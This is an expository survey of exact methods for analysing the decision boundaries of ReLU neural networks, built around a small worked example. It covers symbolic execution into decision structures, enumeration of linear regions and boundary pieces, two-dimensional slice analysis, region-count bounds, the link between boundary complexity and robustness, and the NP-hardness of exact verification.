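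No such argument helps with a classifier, where every part of the boundary matters. Starting the tracer from many pairs of differently classified inputs would find more parts, but it could not prove that none remain. An SMT solver could prove this by searching, after each trace, for a point with f = 0 whose activation pattern the tracer has not visited. Each visited pattern adds one clause to the query. In the worked example, excluding the lower triangle's pattern would lead the solver to a point on the upper segment, such as (0, 1/2). After a second trace, the solver would report that no such point remains. For a larger network, this final query would be difficult because it covers the entire input space, much like the ACAS Xu property on which Reluplex timed out.

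## Can a network be rewritten so that its boundary can be read off?

Tracing describes the boundary as a list of pieces. One can also rewrite the whole network as a decision tree whose tests are linear inequalities in the inputs and whose leaves each hold an affine function or a class. The main tool is symbolic execution, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to explore every path a program can take.

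### Networks as programs

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, translate a ReLU network into a program with only two kinds of statement. The weights of a layer become an assignment, which replaces the current values by affine functions of them. Each ReLU becomes a branch, which sets a value to zero if it is not positive. The worked example takes four lines:

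1. z1 ← x1 − x2 and z2 ← x2 − x1
2. if z1 ≤ 0 then z1 ← 0
3. if z2 ≤ 0 then z2 ← 0
4. return z1 + z2 − 1/2

Handling the neurons one at a time keeps the program short. A layer of n neurons needs n two-way branches, whereas a single branch for the whole layer would need 2ⁿ cases. The program has the same number of paths either way.

Symbolic execution runs this program on the symbols x1 and x2 instead of on numbers. It keeps the current values as affine functions of the inputs, together with a path condition, which lists the inequalities an input must satisfy to reach the current point in the program. At an assignment, it composes the affine functions. At a branch, it continues with two copies of the state, adding z > 0 to one path condition and z ≤ 0 to the other. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues,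 2023) states these steps as formal rules and illustrates them with |x1 − x2|, the worked example without its constant. The path on which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive develops as follows.

| After line | z1 | z2 | Path condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 − x2 | x2 − x1 | none |
| 2 | x1 − x2 | x2 − x1 | x1 − x2 > 0 |
| 3 | x1 − x2 | 0 | x1 − x2 > 0 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0 |

Line 4 returns x1 − x2 − 1/2. The second inequality follows from the first, so the path condition simplifies to x1 > x2.

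If neuron 2 were also active, the path condition would contain x1 − x2 > 0 and x2 − x1 > 0, which add up to 0 > 0. A solver detects the contradiction, and the execution stops exploring that path. The two remaining paths have the conditions x2 > x1 and x1 = x2. Every input satisfies exactly one path condition, so the feasible paths correspond to the linear regions.

### Typed Affine Decision Structures

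Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues store the paths in a Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS), a binary tree with a linear inequality at each inner node and an affine function at each leaf. If identical subtrees are shared, the structure is a graph instead. "Typed" refers to the numbers of inputs and outputs, which must match when a program combines two structures. If the earlier tests on a path determine the answer to a later one, the program removes the later test. In the worked example, the answer x1 − x2 > 0 makes the test of neuron 2 unnecessary, which reduces the tree from four leaves to three.

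The leaves still contain scores, and one more step turns them into classes. A TADS can be composed with another by substituting each leaf of the first into the tests of the second. Here the second consists of the single test "is the score positive?", and the result is a complete description of the classifier:

- If x1 − x2 > 0, the class is positive when x1 − x2 > 1/2 and negative otherwise.
- If x2 − x1 > 0, the class is positive when x2 − x1 > 1/2 and negative otherwise.
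- If x1 = x2, the class is negative.

Each score test that remains after pruning gives one piece of the boundary, which is the set of inputs that satisfy the path condition and make the two sides of the test equal. On the third path the score is always −1/2, so that path has no test and adds no piece to the boundary.

Pruning removes much more in a slightly larger network. Schlüter and Nolte's main example has two inputs and seven hidden neurons, four in the first layer and three in the second. The full tree has 2⁷ = 128 leaves, and the pruned one has 13. The first-layer neurons form two opposed pairs, like the pair in the worked example, so only four of their 16 combinations occur on a region with positive area. The second layer divides these four regions into 13. Four of the 13 leaves contain the constant zero, so merging them would leave ten.

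With composition, one can also build the structure layer by layer and prune after each layer. A composed structure's size is at most on the order of the product of the two original sizes. The same limit applies to adding and subtracting structures. Subtraction allows an exact comparison of two networks, since they compute the same function if and only if their difference is zero on every feasible path.

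For example, one ReLU neuron and one linear neuron are enough to compute f, as noted in the first section. This smaller network is g = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2) − 1/2. Combining the three paths of f with the two paths of g gives six cases, three of which are feasible. In each feasible case, f − g simplifies to zero, which proves that the two networks agree everywhere.

When two networks differ, the difference structure shows where and by how much. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks with identical architecture but different training settings to approximate |x1 − x2| at the corners of the unit square. The difference structure was about twice the size of either network's structure. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. Yet the two classifiers agreed at the centre and disagreed mainly along the borders between classes. Large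 differences in output are therefore a poor guide to differences in the decision boundary, and a comparison of boundaries should use the structures that contain classes. An SMT solver could also decide whether the classifiers agree, usually with less computation, but it would return a single point of disagreement instead of the whole set.

### Converting controllers to decision trees

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, apply a similar conversion to networks that choose one of several actions, and call the results soft decision trees. Each node passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a smooth function and compares the result with 0.5. This is equivalent to checking whether the sum is positive, so these particular trees make ordinary yes-or-no decisions.

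The algorithm starts with one node for the whole input space and applies three rules:

1. If some neuron can be both active and inactive among the inputs that reach the node, split on that neuron.
2. If every neuron's state is fixed but two actions can each have the highest score, split where their scores are equal.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf and label it with its action.

The algorithm uses linear programs to check whether each side of a split contains any inputs, so it never creates an infeasible branch. The splits under rule 2 are the candidates for boundary pieces.

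Chang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, actions and layers, the number of nodes grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. The exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the guarantee is useful only for shallow networks with few inputs.

They tested controllers for two standard simulations. In MountainCar, a car must climb a hill, and the network has two inputs, the car's position and velocity. CartPole requires balancing a pole on a cart and has four inputs. The largest MountainCar network they describe has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A tree that split on all 64 neurons would have 2⁶⁴ leaves, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The algorithm converted every controller in less than a minute, and the proportion of branches it avoided rose with the number of layers.

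The conversion was meant to make verification faster. To prove that a controller reaches its goal within T steps, the solver needs a formula containing T copies of the controller, so any simplification applies to every copy. Within 60,000 seconds, the solver could handle 38 steps with a network that had a single hidden neuron, and 64 with the equivalent three-leaf tree. For CartPole, it could not get beyond 10 steps with either version.

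Chang and colleagues then verified one or two steps at a time, enclosing the reachable states in a rectangle after each stage. Verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks on MountainCar, but only up to twice as fast on CartPole. The trees grow faster on CartPole, which Chang and colleagues attribute to its larger number of inputs. They used their own solver, which combines Z3 and Gurobi, and left broader comparisons with current verification tools to future work. The speed-up is therefore relative to a plain encoding of the network, and a specialised verifier might also be faster than that encoding.

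### Computing the feasible paths once

An SMT solver normally starts again for each new property, although the network's feasible paths never change. Böing, Howar and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, separate finding these paths from checking properties. They first list the feasible paths using dynamic symbolic execution, which drops a path as soon as its condition becomes contradictory. Then, to verify a property, they check for each path whether some input satisfies the path condition and violates the property. These small queries are independent, so they can run in parallel.

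On a network with 19 ReLUs, listing all 524,288 patterns and checking them afterwards did not finish in five days, while checking after each layer took five hours, or 50 minutes with parallel processing. Böing and colleagues found that only about 1 per cent of the patterns in their tests were feasible, which would be roughly 5,000 for this network.

They measured the benefit of reuse on a network with 38 ReLUs:

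| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| List the feasible paths, once | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the listed paths | 5 min 25 s |
| Check the same property with MathSAT | 43 min |
| Check the same property with Z3 | 5.9 days |

The method is about nine times faster than Z3, even for a single property. It saves under 38 minutes per property compared with MathSAT, so it takes about 24 properties to make up for the initial 15 hours. That could be worthwhile for a system such as ACAS Xu, for which users check many properties, but its networks have 300 ReLUs each. Z3 and MathSAT are both general-purpose solvers, and Böing and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

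The share of feasible patterns must fall below 1 per cent in larger networks for the method to remain practical. With 38 ReLUs, 1 per cent of all patterns would be 2.7 billion, far too many to check in five minutes, so the feasible share there must have been much smaller.

### Exact boundaries on a line or a plane

The number of paths falls sharply if the analysis covers only a small part of the input space. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) proposes keeping the analysis exact but restricting it to a two-dimensional slice. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur) describes a later tool that handles both lines and planes. The tool cuts polygons layer by layer, as SplineCam later did, but stores each polygon as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order. As in Berzins's method, the signs of a neuron's input at the corners show whether the neuron cuts the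 polygon, and interpolation gives the new corners. Ordinary linear algebra then gives the decision boundary within each final polygon.

Much of SyReNN's speed comes from storing each polygon as a list of corners instead of a list of inequalities. A standard program that used inequalities took more than 0.1 seconds to pass a single polygon through the first layer of an ACAS Xu network. SyReNN takes about 0.1 seconds for the entire network, including more than 30,000 polygons. This advantage disappears in higher dimensions. Sotoudeh and colleagues describe a version for any number of dimensions, but found that keeping track of all the faces took too much computation.

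Each of the eight ACAS Xu plots fixes the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft, so only the intruder's relative position varies. For several image classifiers, the slice is a triangle with three images at its corners and blends of them inside. The table gives the size of the result and the fastest reported time for the plots and the image classifiers.

| Network | Neurons | Polygons | Time |
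|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, eight slices | 300 | 30,769 to 38,965 | 0.09 to 0.12 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 210 | 7,852 | 0.03 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers | 1,610 | 460,236 | 1.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 4.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 9 layers | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 4.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 3,000 | 295,888 | 1.9 s |

The ACAS Xu plots revealed behaviour that a developer would want to know about. When the intruder is behind and to the left, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder, in a band of positions. It also advises "strong right" or "strong left" in small patches where the advice should be a weak turn.

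Sotoudeh and colleagues object to the simpler method of sampling the slice on a grid because nobody can know in advance how fine the grid must be. The polygon counts support this objection. A 100 × 100 grid has only 10,000 points, so at least two thirds of the polygons on any of these slices would contain no sample. Many of those polygons are far from any boundary, but a small patch of wrong advice could fall entirely between the sample points.

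They also compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, a sound approximate method that bounds the scores over a whole box of inputs. With the slice divided into 625 boxes, DeepPoly took 25 to 28 seconds and left most of the interesting area undecided. With 10,000 boxes, it took 6.5 to just over 7 minutes, and the borders were still blurred. This task suits SyReNN unusually well and doesn't test DeepPoly's ability to handle boxes with hundreds of dimensions.

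SyReNN computes in floating-point arithmetic, so the corners it computes may be slightly misplaced. A user who needs certainty would have to modify the program to use exact fractions, or use them to check the result.

### What a slice can establish

Apart from rounding, a plot of a slice shows exactly how the network behaves there. Every point in a misclassified area of the plot is a real counterexample, and if the plot has no such area, the slice contains no counterexamples. Some questions concern only the points in a slice. For instance, the images made by adding more and more fog to one photograph can form a straight line in pixel space, and analysing that line settles whether the class stays the same at every level of fog. Integrated Gradients, the attribution method mentioned earlier, is also defined by the network's behaviour on a line, so SyReNN can compute it exactly, whereas earlier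 tools approximated it.

A slice proves nothing about inputs outside it. On the line x2 = 0.1, the worked example changes class once, at x1 = 0.6, and the other boundary segment can't be detected from this line. On the diagonal, the example never changes class. The distance to the boundary within a slice is an upper bound on the true distance, so it can show that an input is fragile but not that it is robust. For example, the boundary is 0.3 away from (0.9, 0.1) along x2 = 0.1, but the true Euclidean distance is 0.212.

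The shapes on a plot are equally unreliable. Two separate islands of one class may be connected outside the slice, just as a cut across the two arms of a horseshoe shows two separate pieces. Plotting more slices reduces the risk of missing something but doesn't eliminate it. The eight ACAS Xu plots cover eight combinations of heading and speed out of infinitely many, whereas a single Reluplex proof can cover a whole range of headings and speeds. For an image with 784 pixels, each plot leaves 782 dimensions unexplored.

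### Is a tree an explanation?

Schlüter and colleagues call TADS "white-box" models because people generally regard decision trees and linear functions as easy to understand. In *Towards Formal Explainability*, Schlüter (2025) develops this into a general method for explaining networks. He argues that a network's internal representations are hard to understand because they are distributed over many neurons, non-linear, and "sub-symbolic", meaning that they don't correspond to human concepts. A tree that computes the same function removes the first two difficulties.

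These trees can be too large to read. The tree with 13 leaves fits on a page, but a tree for just one ACAS Xu slice needs more than 30,000 leaves. Even a single path can be too much to read. The smallest MNIST network in the table has 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, so the condition for one path can contain 200 inequalities with 784 coefficients each, or 156,800 coefficients in all. Each step is simple arithmetic, but no reader could take in that many numbers. The third difficulty also remains, because each inequality compares a weighted sum of pixels with a constant.

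The order of the tests doesn't help a reader either. Algorithms that learn decision trees from data usually put the most informative tests near the top, while a TADS begins with the first neuron of the first layer, even if that neuron matters little. TADS also have no unique standard form, so two of them can look quite different and still represent the same function. Schlüter and colleagues explain that fixing the order of the tests, which gives some simpler kinds of decision diagram a unique form, would typically make the size of a TADS doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

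They acknowledge the size problem and describe the conversion as trading size for transparency. They suggest simplifying the structure wherever small errors are acceptable, but note that this is circular because one must build the structure before simplifying it. Schlüter and Nolte regard complete structures as infeasibly large for most networks of interest, which have at least 100 neurons. Their alternative is a partial TADS, which follows only the paths a user asks about and can stop at any layer. This keeps the structure small, but it describes the boundary only along paths the user has followed to the end.

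These structures are easier to justify when they will be used by a program rather than read by a person. Comparing two networks, checking many properties or verifying a controller over dozens of steps requires an exact description, but nobody has to read it. The most readable results so far are plots of two-input controllers and of slices, which show the boundary without the tree.

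## How many pieces does the boundary have?

Exact methods take longer when they have to visit more linear regions or boundary pieces. Each region contains at most one boundary piece, so any upper bound on the number of regions is also an upper bound on the number of pieces.

### The largest possible number of regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron changes state on a hyperplane, and the regions are the parts into which these n hyperplanes divide the d-dimensional input space. A new hyperplane splits every region it passes through. The hyperplanes already in place cut the new one into parts, one for each of those regions, so it adds at most as many regions as n − 1 hyperplanes can make in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step shows that n hyperplanes make at most

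C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Hyperplanes reach this maximum unless they have some special alignment, such as being parallel or, like the two lines in the worked example, coinciding.

For n = 32, the maximum is 529 with two inputs, 5,489 with three and 107,594,213 with ten. Once d reaches 32, the sum includes every term and equals 2³², or about 4.3 billion, so every activation pattern can occur. Even a small image has hundreds of inputs, so the geometry may allow every pattern for a layer of this size.

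In a deeper network, the neurons of the next layer also change state on hyperplanes inside each existing region, so that layer can cut each region into at most the number of parts given by the sum above. With ℓ − 1 hidden layers, the limit is that sum raised to the power ℓ − 1, which for fixed d is of order n^((ℓ−1)d). A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each can have at most 529³ regions, about 148 million. A layer with only r < d neurons lowers the limit for every layer after it, because those layers receive at most r independent directions and their sums stop at C(n,r). *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) uses this fact to sharpen the limits for a related type of network.

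Adding layers can multiply the number of regions, and the number of boundary pieces with it. For example, a layer of two neurons can compute 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 1/2) for a single input t between 0 and 1. As t goes from 0 to 1, the result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer folds the interval in half. A second identical layer folds it again. After k such layers, the output is a zigzag with 2ᵏ straight parts, each of which crosses the value 1/2 once. A classifier that subtracts 1/2 at the end therefore has 2ᵏ boundary points. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, give 1,024 boundary points, while a single layer of 20 neurons divides a line into at most 21 regions. In the worked example, |x1 − x2| folds the square once, along its diagonal, which turns a single threshold into two boundary pieces.

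Montúfar and colleagues extended this idea to d inputs in 2014. They divided each layer's neurons among the coordinates, so that each coordinate folds into about n/d parts and each layer makes (n/d)^d copies of whatever follows. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) describes the construction layer by layer and shows that it gives on the order of (n/d)^((ℓ−2)d)·n^d regions. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) states the result in the same form. For three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs, the two folding layers make 256 × 256 copies and the last layer cuts each into 529 parts, which gives about 35 million regions, within a factor of five of the upper limit.

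Depth helps less if one fixes the number of weights instead of the width. Su and Liu prove that with Λ parameters and T hidden layers, the maximum grows as Λ^(d⌈T/2⌉). Adding a second hidden layer doesn't raise the exponent, because two adjacent layers of width n need n² weights between them, but adding a third does.

### Random and trained networks

These maxima require very particular weights. Hanin and Rolnick proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions on randomly chosen weights, the expected number of regions is at most of the order of Nᵈ, where N is the total number of hidden neurons (summarised in Patel and Montúfar, 2024, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*). Depth no longer appears in the exponent, so arranging the same neurons in more layers gives no exponential gain.

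Recent exact counts suggest that trained networks behave similarly. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small classifiers on clusters of points and counted every region in the input space. The table shows their averages for four inputs and layers of 16 neurons. For comparison, the third column applies the one-layer formula to the same total number of neurons, and the last column gives the limit for the layered network.

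| Hidden layers | Regions counted | One layer with as many neurons | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 16 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 40 trillion |

With one layer, training cannot change the number of regions, because it only moves the hyperplanes. With more layers, the average counts stayed within 10 per cent of the one-layer formula, although individual networks varied by more than that. The match was looser with five inputs, where four-layer networks averaged 5.0 million regions, compared with 8.3 million for a single layer of 64 neurons.

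A network can have far fewer regions than the maximum and still have too many to visit. For a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons that predicts house prices, Gaines and Bi stopped after visiting 8 million regions. The individual regions stay simple. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. Visiting all the regions takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many of them.

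The task also affects how many regions a trained network has. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square. They gave the points random labels, which a network can only memorise, and made the task harder by adding points. Before training, the networks had about 1,151 regions in the square.

| Training points | Regions after 50,000 passes through the data |
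|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

Harder tasks lead to more regions up to a point, beyond which the count collapses. With 10,000 points, the networks formed no useful decision boundary. A different initialisation or optimiser raised the count for 5,000 points but left it below its starting value. The architecture allows tens of millions of regions, so the networks can't have run out, and the collapse probably reflects a failure of training. The labels were random, however, and a hard task with a real pattern might give different results.

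An experiment on networks with one input also suggests that training rarely finds efficient constructions such as the zigzag. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce functions made of a known number of straight parts. For 16 parts, the theoretical minimum is 5 neurons, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144. For 24 parts, no network succeeded, even with 192 neurons.

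Networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can also have very different numbers of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same architecture in several ways and counted regions on a two-dimensional slice through three images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1 per cent accuracy, while a network trained to place images of the same class close together had 41,413 regions and 82.0 per cent accuracy.

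### Counting boundary pieces exactly

The number of regions is a poor predictor of the number of boundary pieces. In the worked example, changing the constant from −1/2 to −2 removes the boundary from the square but leaves both regions unchanged. One of the SEEV networks had 1,024 neurons, but its zero level crossed only 15 regions.

One way to count the pieces is to treat the output f as one more neuron. Gaines and Bi prove that adding a neuron at the end of a network raises the region count by exactly the number of flat pieces on which that neuron changes state. In the worked example, adding f raises the count from two regions to four, so the boundary has two pieces. But this method requires counting all the regions twice, once without f and once with it.

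Piwek and colleagues take a different route, through tropical geometry, a branch of algebra in which taking a maximum plays the role of addition. They write f as F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of several affine functions and therefore convex. To do this for a whole network, suppose that a neuron's input is already p − q, with p and q of this form. Then

ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q,

which is again a difference of two such maxima. Adding two maxima gives the maximum of all pairwise sums, and a negative weight simply swaps the roles of p and q. One can therefore carry the two lists of affine functions through the network layer by layer.

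The next step represents each affine function a·x + b in the lists as a point (a, b) in d + 1 dimensions, called its dual point. If a function is never the largest in its list, its dual point lies below the upper hull of the list's points, the part of their convex hull visible from above. The program can discard such points after every layer.

Finally, the program computes the upper hull of the points of F and G together, which represents max(F, G). Each edge of this hull joins two affine functions that tie for the largest value somewhere. If one belongs to F and the other to G, then F = G where they tie, so f is zero there and the edge corresponds to a boundary piece. If both belong to F or both to G, the edge marks a crease in that function away from the boundary.

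In the worked example, F is the maximum of x1 − x2, 0 and x2 − x1, and G is the constant 1/2. The dual points of F are (1, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and G has one dual point, (0, 0, 1/2). The point (0, 0, 0) lies directly below G's point, so it is not on the upper hull. The upper hull has two edges, from (0, 0, 1/2) to (1, −1, 0) and from (0, 0, 1/2) to (−1, 1, 0). Both edges join G's point to a point of F, and they correspond to the boundary pieces x1 − x2 = 1/2 and x2 − x1 = 1/2.

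The same points give the number of regions, which equals the number of corners on the upper hull of all sums of a point of F and a point of G. In this example, the sums are F's three points raised by 1/2. The middle point lies on the line between the other two, so the hull has two corners and there are two regions.

Earlier work using tropical geometry found only a set that contains the boundary, which gives only an upper limit on the number of pieces. The pairwise sums take up most of the exact method's running time, although most of them don't affect the boundary. Piwek and colleagues consider the method impractical for large models, especially as the number of inputs or layers grows. Their experiments use networks with two inputs and two hidden layers.

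### Boundary pieces before and after training

The two classifiers in the first section, whose boundaries have 491 and 254 pieces, were trained on a task with two interlocking spirals. Piwek and colleagues also used each of three methods to train ten networks with two layers of 30 neurons. The table gives the averages. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how well the classifier withstands small random changes to its inputs.

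| Training | Boundary pieces | Regions | Accuracy | Robustness to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% | – |
| ordinary | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3 |
| with noise added to the inputs | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 98.1 |
| adversarial | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 98.9 |

Adversarial training reduced the number of pieces by 31 per cent on average, and by 48 per cent for the illustrated pair. Networks trained the ordinary way sometimes missed the spiral shape altogether, so part of the difference may come from how well the networks learned the task.

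Ordinary training reduced the number of regions by a fifth but quadrupled the number of boundary pieces. The sum of squared weights usually peaked first, followed by the number of regions and then the number of boundary pieces, which also took longest to settle. Piwek and colleagues conclude that the number of boundary pieces is largely independent of the other measures.

The counts during training support that conclusion better than the final counts do. For all three training methods, the final number of boundary pieces on the spirals is about a fifth of the number of regions. The support is stronger on a simpler task with nine clusters of points, where the network has layers of 10 neurons. Adding noise raised the number of regions from 190 to 216, while the number of boundary pieces fell slightly, from 43 to 41.

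### What a piece count leaves out

The number of pieces doesn't depend on how long they are or how sharply the boundary bends between them. Suppose we add 0.000001·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) to the worked example. The new neuron changes state on the other diagonal, which crosses both segments, so the boundary now has four pieces instead of two, even though it has moved by less than a millionth.

A boundary with many pieces can also have a simple shape. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (Vallin, Larsson and Larson, 2023) classifies the boundaries of networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of d neurons. For almost all weights, all 2ᵈ activation patterns occur. If the constant in the output layer is negative, as in the worked example, f can reach zero in a region only if at least one active neuron has a positive output weight. If m of the output weights are negative, 2ᵐ patterns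 have no such neuron. Each of the other patterns contributes one piece, so the boundary has exactly 2ᵈ − 2ᵐ pieces.

The boundary has the most pieces when no output weight is negative, but f is then convex, so the boundary encloses a convex set. With ten inputs, such a boundary has 1,023 pieces. If five output weights are negative, it has only 992, but it bends one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, like a saddle. Apart from stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting, these networks can produce only d different boundaries, one for each value of m from 0 to d − 1. With more layers, the number of pieces can grow very quickly, but Vallin and colleagues point out that the pieces are not independent, because all the new pieces a layer creates extend along combinations of just d new directions.

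The formula gives 2² − 2⁰ = 3 pieces for the worked example. The example has only two because its neurons are exact opposites, a special case that the theorem excludes. If we change the second neuron's input from x2 − x1 to x2 − 0.9·x1, the third piece appears, from (5, 4.5) to (5, 5), far outside the unit square. It joins the other two, so the boundary is connected in the plane but still consists of two separate segments inside the square. A count over the whole input space may therefore include pieces far from any realistic input, and it doesn't show how many separate parts the boundary has.

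### Are simpler boundaries more robust?

Piwek and colleagues argue that training should aim directly for a simpler decision boundary, because this would make classifiers more robust. In their experiments, both methods of robust training reduced the number of boundary pieces. The effect is clear on the spirals but small on the nine clusters, where adversarial training reduced the count from 43 to 36 and raised the robustness score only from 96.4 to 97.2.

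For larger networks, researchers have studied the regions near the data instead of boundary pieces. Humayun and colleagues reported in 2024 that, late in training, the number of regions near the training points drops sharply while robustness to adversarial examples improves. Patel and Montúfar observed a similar pattern and offer a partial explanation. They define local complexity as the average density of the walls between regions near the data, after adding a little random noise to the network's biases. They prove that this density limits how much the output can vary over the data. With few walls nearby, the output can change only slowly, so a small perturbation has less effect.

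However, a slowly changing score is not enough for robustness. An input whose score is close to zero can lie near the boundary even where the gradient is small. Multiplying f by 0.001 also shrinks every gradient without moving the boundary.

In some cases, the number of pieces is also clearly unrelated to robustness. A boundary consisting of one straight line can pass very close to every training point. The added neuron in the example above doubled the number of pieces but changed no distance to the boundary by more than a millionth. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, the networks with the fewest regions were those that had failed to learn a boundary.

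More regions near the data can even be useful. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) pulled the inputs of neurons towards zero early in training, which moved the walls between regions closer to the data points. This increased the number of regions and improved performance on small artificial datasets. On the large ImageNet photograph collection, final accuracy was the same or slightly better. These results count against treating a low region count as a goal in itself, though they concern accuracy and so don't contradict a claim about robustness.

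Most plausibly, robust training pushes the boundary away from the data, and a boundary with more room needs fewer bends. A low piece count would then be a side effect of robustness, not its cause. Piwek and colleagues could not test this because they had no practical way to reduce the number of pieces directly. The penalty that SEEV uses to simplify the zero level of a barrier function might make such a test possible for classifiers with few inputs. The test would compare networks that have different numbers of pieces but similar accuracy and similar distances from the boundary to the training data.

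## Is the exponential cost of exact analysis unavoidable?

Every exact method described so far takes exponential time on some networks, usually because it works through regions or activation patterns one by one. A cleverer algorithm might avoid this enumeration. Complexity theory can show that a fast exact verifier would also solve other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm in decades, though it can't rule out such a verifier absolutely.

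### From a logical formula to a network

To show that a problem is hard, computer scientists usually compare it with 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a list of m clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "X1 or X2 or not X3". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Such a choice is easy to check, even if it is hard to find, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check in this sense. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture called P ≠ NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for 3-SAT.

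Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that verification queries are NP-hard, and Sälzer and Lange later extended the result to very simple networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction that one can check by hand. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable Xᵢ. The alternative "Xᵢ" has the value xᵢ, and "not Xᵢ" has the value 1 − xᵢ. Each clause gets four neurons:

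- Three neurons compute ReLU(t − 1/2), where t is the value of one alternative. The output adds 2/3 of each.
- The fourth computes ReLU(A − 1/3), where A is the average of the three values. The output subtracts it.

If every input is 0 or 1, a clause contributes the following amounts:

| True alternatives | Added by the first three neurons | Subtracted by the fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
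| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause therefore contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 can't raise a clause's contribution above 1/3. For any t between 0 and 1, (2/3)ReLU(t − 1/2) is at most t/3, so the first three neurons add at most A. The fourth subtracts at least A − 1/3, which leaves at most 1/3. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output, because if a clause is unsatisfied after rounding, its three values were all at most 1/2 before, so its first three neurons were inactive and it contributed at most 0. The maximum over all inputs is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

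Subtracting m/3 − 1/6 from the output gives a function f that reaches 1/6 if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds −1/6 if it isn't. In both cases, f is negative at the centre of the unit cube, where every input is 1/2. The decision boundary, f = 0, therefore enters the cube exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether the boundary enters the cube, even one that works only for networks with one hidden layer, would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

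The worked example is the smallest case of a similar reduction, which Soltanalian also describes. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The reduction gives each node an input and each edge two neurons that compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|, then adds these values across all edges. The largest value this sum takes on the unit cube is the size of the best cut. For a triangle it is 2, reached by putting one node at 1 and the others at 0. For a single edge, the sum is |x1 − x2|, which is the worked example without its constant. The example is easy because it has only one edge, but Max-Cut in general is NP-hard.

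### Does noise on the weights help?

Hard instances often depend on exact coincidences, such as two neurons with opposite inputs. A small random change to every weight would destroy these coincidences, so it might make verification fast. Similarly, the simplex method takes exponentially long on some specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng proved that it is fast on average after small random noise is added to the numbers. This approach, called smoothed analysis, averages the running time over the noise and takes the worst case over the original problem.

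Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias of a network. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. He proves that every exact verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks, averaged over the noise, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Most researchers think such algorithms are about as unlikely as P = NP.

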